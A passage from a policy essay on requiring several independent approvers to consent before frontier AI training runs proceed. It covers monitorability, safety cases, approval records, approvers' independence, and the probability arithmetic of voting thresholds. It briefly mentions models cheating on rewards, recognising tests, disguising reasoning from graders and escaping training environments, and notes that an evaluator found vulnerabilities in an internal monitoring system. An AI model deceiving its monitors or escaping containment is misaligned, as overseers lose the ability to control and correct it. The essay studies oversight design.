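Amodei's outline would add a public authority that could block a training run. The run could go ahead unless the authority blocked it, whereas a joint approval rule would forbid the run until enough parties had approved it. The outline would provide such a rule with legal force, a risk assessment at the start of training, and a period in which the approvers could examine a finished model.

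All of this is still a proposal. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would also need a trigger, because someone would have to decide which training runs might produce such a system.

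### OpenAI's thresholds

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want shared capability thresholds and limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

As a yardstick for the thresholds they favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. For a text of *n* tokens it is

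perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model reads four tokens and had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity has advantages as a shared threshold. A company can calculate it with little compute at any checkpoint, and it tends to fall smoothly during pretraining, so the company could predict roughly when its model would reach an agreed value. The companies would have to use the same test text, keep it out of their training data and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

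Reinforcement learning is the bigger problem. It can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, which sometimes get worse. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the runs that approvers would worry about most. The "other evaluations" that OpenAI mentions would be needed to detect them.

The essay says developers should mainly have to show monitorability to pass the first threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it states this in its reasoning. OpenAI chose this criterion because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

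NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman described the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The essay gives no value for any threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity over time, and that Pachocki had called for shared measures of progress a week earlier. A standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 might supply the numbers. A joint approval rule could then use the thresholds to determine when a company must ask for a vote, and could adopt the principle that the company must prove its safeguards before it proceeds.

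### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. One part of it might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The evidence could be that testers tried to break out of the restricted training environment and failed. The claim would hold only for the version they tested, so if engineers changed the environment, they would have to make that part of the argument again.

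OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such a case can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

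The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Developers should:

- clean the training tasks, with both AI agents and people checking them, so that a model does not earn rewards for cheating;
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress;
- hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise its thoughts;
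- use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the restricted environments and find gaps;
- keep agents' transcripts in storage that no one can later edit;
- monitor the run live, with an alert that can pause it automatically.

Much of this would be useful to an outside approver, especially the transcripts, which an auditor could check against the company's account of what happened. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining or the use of a finished model inside the company.

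By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI still writes and judges the case itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee that decision. Joint approval would require OpenAI to submit the same case to outsiders who could reject it.

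### An approval record

The approvers would need to vote on something more exact than "the next model". An approval record sets out what they have agreed to. The invented example below is for a company that wants to train a model, Cedar-3, with help from its existing model, Cedar-2.

| Field | What the approvers agree to | What forces a new vote |
|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | The company pretrains Cedar-3 from scratch. Cedar-2 helps with the research and supplies 5% of the data. | Another model contributes data, weights or research |
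| Code and data | Fingerprints of the training code, the data files, the reinforcement learning tasks and the graders | Any change that is not on an agreed list of routine repairs |
| Compute ceiling | 2 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, including failed attempts | The company expects to exceed either figure |
| Tasks left to AI | Cedar-2 may write and test code and propose new algorithms. It may not edit monitors, graders or logs. | Cedar-2 takes on another task, or the company adopts a new training algorithm |
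| Safety case | Version 3, covering containment, monitoring and theft of the weights | An agent escapes, or monitors perform worse than the case claims |
| Expiry date | The run starts by March 31, 2027 and ends by September 30, 2027 | The company needs more time |

The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file gives a different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. An auditor who had read the training code could later compare fingerprints to confirm that the company was running that code, though a match would not show that the code was safe. The approvers would sign a fingerprint of the whole record, so the company could not change a line after the vote without being detected.

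Reinforcement learning complicates approval because much of its training data comes from attempts the model makes after the approvers vote. They can fingerprint the tasks and graders beforehand and inspect the transcripts of those attempts afterwards.

Suppose the run starts in March. In April a chip fails, and engineers repair the program that feeds in the data. The repair is on the agreed list, so they report it and carry on. In June, Cedar-2 proposes the algorithm that saves 30% of the computation. The run would stay within its ceiling, but the approvers assessed a different algorithm and would have expected a weaker model, so the company must ask them again. By August the company has used 4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning and wants to use 2 × 10²⁵ more. The total would then be 6 × 10²⁵, which is above the limit, so the increase needs another vote. If the approvers have not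 decided by the end of September, the default outcome written into the rule applies.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, reports that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can halt further model output in its research work within 35 seconds of an order. If an approval expired, that output could therefore stop almost at once, provided the company gave the order.

A company could fill in the record carefully and still miss its purpose. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments that Amodei wants and who would decide whether they were good enough. He doubts that any required report would be hard for a determined company to game. He cites Anthropic, which he says wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, while keeping its own policy alongside it. The concern applies most to the safety case, where a company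 can be vague more easily than it can about a fingerprint or a compute ceiling. An approver with access to the company's systems would still have to check that the fingerprint and compute figures were true.

### One vote per run, class or stage

The most exact arrangement would be a vote on every run. OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also assessed individual jobs before letting them resume after the Hugging Face attack. Many stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's own staff could handle that many decisions, at considerable cost and delay, but five outside bodies would probably fall behind or start approving runs without reading the records.

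The approvers could instead approve a class of runs. For 90 days, they might allow any reinforcement learning run on Cedar-3 that had no internet access and used less than 5 × 10²⁴ operations. This would let ordinary research continue, but forty runs near that limit would together use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, as much as the whole pretraining allowance. A class approval would therefore need to limit the total operations as well as those in each run. It would also need to expire soon, because a discovery in one run can make all the later ones more powerful.

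Within the company, OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. These stages do not quite fit successor training. OpenAI defines the research stage to include using models in restricted environments as well as training them, so a new model might help develop the next one before either review.

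For this purpose, it would be better to hold one vote before pretraining, another before large-scale reinforcement learning and a third before the new model works on its successors. Class approvals could cover the small experiments in between. The approvers would then make about three major decisions per model, plus any required by changes to the record. Anthropic's January decision about whether to begin pretraining and the end of its 14-day wait would each need a vote.

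## Who should hold a vote

Each of these votes needs someone who understands an approval record and is free to reject it. Few people meet both conditions. Most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

Of the five approvers in the earlier example, the developer's safety committee would know the most but be the least independent. The international body might be the most independent, but it does not exist, and it would have to hire its experts from the same small pool as the other approvers.

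### Four tests of independence

Anyone can check an approver's independence from a developer by asking four questions:

- Funding: would the approver lose income, or see its investments fall in value, if it refused?
- Appointment: can the developer choose or remove the people who vote?
- Information: can the approver get evidence that the developer did not select?
- Jurisdiction: could one government or court give orders to both?

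Approvers' independence from one another also matters. If a regulator chooses and pays the auditor, a minister who wants a training run to go ahead needs to persuade only the regulator. Much the same is true of two agencies of one government.

Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. These are good conditions for someone who writes reports, but they don't specify who picks the evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which concerns some experts.

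### The developer's own people

A safety officer inside the company can read the code, question the engineers and see test results before any outsider does, and so has far more information than any other candidate. But the officer draws a salary from the company and usually owns its shares.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who reportedly signs a risk assessment before each more powerful training run, is an extreme case. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million shares in Kaplan's name as of September 30, 2026, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. Even a founder who is scrupulous about safety puts a large personal fortune at risk by delaying a model.

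Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommends in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that each company set up a board and a technical team to supervise the internal use of new models. Their supervision would cover the decision to let a new model work on its successors, which outsiders rarely see. Both bodies would belong to the company, so they would pass none of the four tests.

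Anthropic has tried to make its directors more independent of its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal form is not enough, because it permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. The company's remedy is the Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic.

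Since Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, the Trust has been able to appoint four of the company's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three. The Trust has no vote on any model. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though it could replace the directors who can. To stop a training run, an alarmed trustee would have to persuade the other trustees, change the board and wait for the new directors to act, and the run might be over by then.

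The seven founders can also dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for extra tests. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although a vote on the Trust may follow different rules.

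Stavros Gadinis, who directs a business law centre at Berkeley, says the agreement between trustees and founders helped delay the release of Claude Mythos by several months. He adds that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the Trust could do against the founders' wishes, or when the company was falling behind.

### OpenAI's safety committee

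The existing body with the clearest power to refuse is at OpenAI. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities there, agreed not to oppose the change in return for written commitments.

Under those undertakings, the Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, who was then the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

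OpenAI would find it hard to abolish such a committee quietly, because the attorneys general could sue. As far as is publicly known, no outside party has similar power to protect Anthropic's Trust.

The committee does less well on the other tests. When the reorganisation took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI's board, and the Foundation owned about 26% of the company. A refusal that lowered OpenAI's value would also have lowered the value of the Foundation's stake. The committee also relies on OpenAI's staff for most of its information.

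The undertakings explicitly cover halting a release. The committee's broader power to require safety measures might extend to a training run, depending on how it is read. OpenAI could settle this by stating that the committee may refuse to let a run start. This would be one of the easiest reforms, since the committee already exists and some of its members know the field.

### A national regulator

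What a regulator can see depends on what the law entitles it to demand. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy testing programme for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would be able to require developers to hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details. Cedar-3, the invented model in the approval record, would exceed that threshold during pretraining alone.

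The bill would make deployment depend on compliance, so a developer might still be able to train Cedar-3 before complying. Whether the developer could then use the model internally would depend on the meaning of "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts from the United States and Europe and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. If a law is meant to give a regulator a vote on training, it would be better to write that in explicitly than to rely on this reading.

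The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's existing testing body. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Hatheway stresses that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" within government. CAISI can advise companies but has no power to refuse permission for a training run.

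A regulator with a vote would have its own incentives. The public would blame it for approving a run that ended in disaster, but if it delayed a useful model, most of the people who lost out would never know. This gives officials a reason to refuse in doubtful cases. Political leaders may push the other way if they want rapid growth or a lead over China, and in the United States the president usually appoints the people who run such agencies. A publicly funded regulator would depend on politicians instead of the developer.

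Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, does not believe policymakers have the skill to design effective safety and security standards for frontier models. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from early 2026, he therefore opposes such standards for now, and he thinks an attempt would probably make laboratories' practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to soon change both what the standards could achieve and what they should aim for.

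This objection is serious for a detailed rulebook but applies less directly to a vote, since an approver can judge one company's evidence about one run without writing rules for every future model. Some researchers also doubt that fixed rules would work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes one of 25 AI researchers surveyed as saying that a more concrete red line becomes "more decoupled" from the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which AI itself dramatically accelerates AI progress.

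A regulator that votes without published standards has wide discretion and may treat similar companies differently. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to build up its technical ability without creating a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A reasonable compromise would be for the law to state the questions the regulator must answer and require written reasons, but leave the technical tests open to revision.

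### Auditors and embedded evaluators

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for outsiders. Its authors include people at the companies concerned (Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft), as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The argument begins with access to information. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, so much of the evidence about an approaching intelligence explosion will exist only inside those companies. As people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. A flawed system could then corrupt the development of its successors. Outside institutions might also have too little time to respond, because each new generation of AI could start work on the next almost immediately.

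Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent third parties to evaluate systems before internal use. Alternatively, these parties could work inside certain companies to audit or supervise research. The paper compares them to the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants, and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It also warns that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. The paper does not propose giving evaluators a vote, so it supports outside scrutiny more strongly than joint approval.

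Ball favours private auditors too, despite his doubts about regulators. He notes that the recent AI safety laws in California and New York do not provide for proactive checks on whether laboratories follow their own plans. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, people argued online about whether the company had complied. Financial accounts are more trustworthy because private auditors, under public supervision, check them against standards. Ball estimates that the fees average less than 0.1% of a listed company's revenue. At that rate, a laboratory with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay less than $50 million a year.

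Who pays an auditor matters more than how much the auditor is paid. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the largest developers should have to hire at least one independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An auditor that wants the developer to hire it again has a reason to approve the training run. Developers could instead pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the auditors. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could no longer reward lenient auditors or drop strict ones.

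### METR inside Anthropic

The most advanced arrangement of this kind began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to The Indian Express, Amodei's September plan would have such evaluators check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and assess training processes as well as finished models. The evaluators have no power to stop training.

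Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic cannot block METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

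Six evaluators are very few for a company with 5,300 employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the scheme to the resident examiners in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice.

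A vote would reduce this problem somewhat. Evaluators who only write reports have to find the weakness themselves, while an approver can refuse until the developer supplies convincing evidence. But six people could not keep doing this at several laboratories at once.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside observer, welcomed Anthropic's commitment and OpenAI's matching one, but he now writes that the promise of employee-like access has not entirely survived "contact with reality". He blames the companies' need to protect intellectual property, and he doubts that tests or audits will have any force without further measures. Other reporting supports his complaint about access. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

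METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Lacking the first two would seldom affect a vote on training, but lacking architectural details might, because the usual estimate of training compute depends on the number of active parameters. An approver who could not see that number would need another way to check the compute ceiling, such as records of how many chips ran and for how long.

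McCandlish said that the review behind METR's heavily redacted November report began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat, so the redactions do not show how well the new access works. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company. A reviewer in this position may reach sound conclusions, but it is still relying largely on the developer's own measurements.

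METR does fairly well on funding. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so its survival should not depend on any single laboratory's goodwill, although it does receive computing credits from the laboratories it works with. It does badly on appointment, because Anthropic invited it and decides which tier it belongs to. METR and Anthropic are both in California, so one American court or agency could give orders to both.

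The evaluator METR has shown technical skill. In March 2026 it reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. But an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets also becomes a target. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Any approver would therefore need security close to the developer's own.

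Giving embedded evaluators a vote may be a mistake. Engineers who talk freely to a visiting researcher may become guarded once that researcher can stop their project. Evaluators who share an office with those engineers for years may also find it harder to refuse them. In bank supervision, examiners inside the bank gather evidence, and the agency that employs them decides what to do. METR's team could likewise report to an approver outside the company.

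### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems;
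3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is useful here because it explicitly covers training. However, it is voluntary and has no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. It sets no standards for an auditor's independence or qualifications and does not require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore follow all four layers and still start a run that its auditor had advised against.

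The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. If Congress did so, it could turn the accord into a basic joint approval rule by requiring both the external auditor and the board committee to consent before the company trains a successor. It would also have to stop the company from choosing its own auditor.

### A rival laboratory

A rival AI company has the technical skill that regulators lack. Its engineers train similar models and know which shortcuts a rushed team might take. It does not depend on the developer for money or appointments, and a foreign rival would also be under a different government. Rivals can already do some of this work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models and published the results.

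Reviewing a future training run would be much harder. The reviewers would need to see algorithms and data that their own company would want. If Anthropic withholds its architecture from a nonprofit, it is very unlikely to show it to OpenAI. Companies planning a merger sometimes use a "clean team", whose members examine confidential information but are barred from passing it to colleagues who could exploit it. A rival's reviewers could work this way, but once they returned to research, they could not easily forget what they had learned.

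A rival also has a motive to refuse approval, because it benefits when a competitor is delayed. It might instead be lenient if it expects to need that competitor's approval for its own next run. Competition law adds another difficulty. Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination on pace would be legally challenging and would need government support.

Microsoft and OpenAI have come nearest to this arrangement with their joint Deployment Safety Board, which they set up to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and partner, and has since also become more of a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it.

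The test was small and seems to have done no serious harm, but it shows a weakness in agreements of this kind. Microsoft had the model, so it was physically able to run the test without approval. It also had both a vote on the board and a product to launch. The companies publish little about the board, which deals with deployment rather than training.

Under Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 agreement, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across most valuable work. The panel's finding would affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. The panel could not approve or forbid a training run, and the companies did not announce who would choose its members. In April 2026 they revised the deal, reportedly making OpenAI's payments independent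 of its technical progress, which would leave the panel with much less to decide.

This panel was designed to settle a commercial dispute, and a safety panel would need different terms. Experts who verify a company's claim after the event only have to judge a finished system, while approvers would have to predict what a system might do before the company trained it.

### An international body

OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority over large AI projects would add an approver outside any one government's control. Such a body could reassure countries that fear each other's laboratories, since none would have to rely on another's regulator. It might also be less likely than a national agency to approve a training run for national advantage.

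The member states of an international body would appoint its leaders and fund it. Wealthy members could therefore threaten to withhold money, and diplomats might choose the governing board's members by nationality rather than expertise. The body's inspectors would also need governments' permission to enter a data centre.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a good precedent for collecting evidence across borders but a poor one for an international veto. It sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. But states can refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced people. The agency also does not license reactors, which national regulators do.

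AI inspectors would also need access to secrets that companies and governments guard closely. An international approver could begin with a narrower task, such as checking compute records and the fingerprints in an approval record, while national evaluators examined the code. This would give it some independent information without a complete copy of every laboratory's methods. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept even this.

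### Powers that exist today

| Arrangement | Power to block | Coverage of training | Who chooses the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Signs the risk assessment; the company can change the rule | Yes | Anthropic |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None over models; can replace most directors | Only through the board | Existing trustees |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Possibly, through required safety measures | The Foundation's board |
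| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Approves some releases | No | The two companies |
| OpenAI–Microsoft expert panel | None over models; verifies a claim of AGI | No | Not announced |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | None; can publish findings | Yes | METR, at Anthropic's invitation |
| White House Accord auditors | None | Yes | Each company |
| CAISI | None | Depends on each agreement | US government |

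No outsider in this table has clear authority to stop a training run. OpenAI's committee can veto releases, but its power over training is unclear. METR's team can examine training, but if Anthropic ignores its advice, it can only go public. An outside approver with authority over training would need legal protection like that the attorneys general secured for the committee, access like that METR negotiated, and money and members that the developer does not control.

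## How many approvals to require

Even well-chosen approvers will sometimes be corrupt, absent or wrong. A handful of bad approvers can pass a dangerous training run if the rule requires few approvals, or hold up a safe one if it requires many.

Nobody knows how often approvers of AI training would fail, because nobody does that job yet. Every probability in the calculations below is an illustrative assumption, so the differences between rules matter more than any one percentage.

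### The arithmetic of a threshold

Take *n* approvers who each fail with probability *p*. Assume for now that they fail independently, so that one approver's failure makes another's no more likely. The probability that at least *k* of them fail is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* approvers out of *n*.

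Capture means gaining lasting influence over an approver so that it serves someone else's interest. Assume that a company has a 10% chance of capturing each of the five approvers in the earlier example. Under a 3-of-5 rule it controls the result if it captures at least three, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or 0.86%. With a single approver the risk would be 10%. Under unanimity the company would have to capture all five, and the risk would be 0.001%.

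The same formula gives the risk of a blocked run. A run that needs *k* approvals is blocked if at least *n* − *k* + 1 approvers withhold theirs, so it takes three approvers to block a 3-of-5 vote but only one to block a unanimous vote. The table assumes that each approver is absent or obstructive 10% of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Company captures enough approvers | Absence or obstruction blocks the run |
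|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single approver would have a 10% risk of each failure, so requiring three of five approvals lowers both risks, which is the basic statistical case for joint approval. Unanimity protects far better against capture, but it would block about 40% of runs.

These figures understate the risk of capture in the five-approver scheme, because one of the five approvers is the developer's own safety committee. If that committee automatically approves the developer's applications, the developer needs only two of the four outside approvers. Its chance of capturing at least two is 5.2%, about six times the earlier figure. Requiring three of the four outside approvers would cut this to 0.37%, but would leave a 5.2% chance that absences block the run.

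### Failures with a shared cause

The small percentages also depend heavily on independence. Assume there is a 2% chance that one event, such as pressure from a government with power over all five approvers, captures them together. The rest of the time, each still has its separate 10% risk. The probability of capture under a 3-of-5 rule is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856 = 0.0284,

or 2.8%. Under unanimity it is 2.0%, about 2,000 times the figure without a common cause.

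Adding approvers helps much less when a common cause can make them fail together. If they fail independently, moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 reduces the risk of capture from 0.86% to 0.09%. With the common cause, the same change reduces it only from 2.8% to 2.1%. Keeping 3-of-5 and halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it further, to 1.8%.

Redundant parts of a machine can all fail from the same cause. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982, after it flew through volcanic ash that clogged them. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the cloud, and it landed safely. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed on a number too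 large for it to handle, and control passed to its backup. The identical backup had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke apart.

Nuclear engineers have included shared causes of failure in their risk calculations since the 1970s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that shared causes can be a major source of failure in highly redundant systems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, still treat them as important contributors to risk at commercial reactors. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often these failures happen from operating records. Nobody has such records for AI approvers, so the 2% could easily be far too low.

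Engineers sometimes make backups different from each other so that they are less likely to fail together. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft over wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Downer reports that in experiments, varied designs were safer than identical ones but less safe than they would be if their failures were fully independent, partly because designers with similar training make similar choices. Approvers could likewise run their own tests under separate funding, but they would still hire from the same few laboratories and might share blind spots.

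### Honest mistakes

An approver whom nobody has captured can still misjudge a run. If each approver passes an unsafe run 20% of the time and refuses a safe one 10% of the time, a 3-of-5 rule passes 5.8% of unsafe runs and refuses 0.86% of safe ones. A 4-of-5 rule passes 0.67% of unsafe runs and refuses 8.1% of safe ones. A unanimity rule passes only 0.03% of unsafe runs but refuses 41% of safe ones.

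In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how many approvals a committee should require. They compared committees with two other structures. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, so it accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee. In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept a project, which is equivalent to a 1-of-*n* rule.

The best threshold in their model depends on the quality of the proposals, which they summarise in one number:

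β = (share of runs that are unsafe × harm from approving one) / (share that are safe × benefit from approving one).

Let *p*₁ be the chance that an approver passes a safe run and *p*₂ the chance that it passes an unsafe one. Requiring *k* approvals is better than requiring *k* + 1 as long as

β < (*p*₁/*p*₂)ᵏ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With the assumed values of 0.9 and 0.2, 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 when β is above about 1.4, and unanimity is better than 4-of-5 when β is above about 51. If one in ten proposed runs is unsafe, 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 once approving an unsafe run does more than about 13 times as much harm as approving a safe run does good, and unanimity is the best rule above about 460 times.

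Anyone who thinks that a bad run could lead to a permanent loss of control over AI will put the ratio above 460, and unanimity would then be the best rule under the model. Refusals may also sacrifice less benefit than they seem to, since a company can usually apply again and so loses time rather than the whole AI model. But companies can also resubmit unsafe runs, and if the approvers judged each application from scratch, a 3-of-5 rule would pass 16% of unsafe runs within three attempts. A second application should therefore have to show what has changed.

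Reviewing in sequence would save scarce experts some work. If each of five approvers saw a run only after the previous one had passed it, then with the same error rates they would make an average of 1.25 reviews of an unsafe run and 4.1 of a safe one, instead of five. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy causes the longest delays. Sequential review would also weaken independence, because the fifth approver would know that the other four had already approved the run.

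Even simultaneous voting doesn't remove this problem under unanimity. Ben-Yashar (2024), in *Flexibility in committee size*, cites an argument by Feddersen and Pesendorfer that a unanimity rule can lead jurors to vote against their true beliefs. A doubtful approver might reason that its vote matters only if the other four approve. On the assumed error rates, four approvals favor safety by about 410 to 1, while its own doubt favors danger by only 8 to 1. It could sensibly conclude that it was mistaken and vote yes. If all five reasoned like this, unanimity would catch far fewer unsafe runs than the formula predicts. Sah and Stiglitz argue that members do best to follow their own evidence, but they compare this only with voting against the evidence, not with approving everything.

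Their model also assumes that the members share the same aims and differ only in judgment. A rival laboratory that withholds approval in order to delay a competitor would violate both this assumption and the formula's assumption of independence.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

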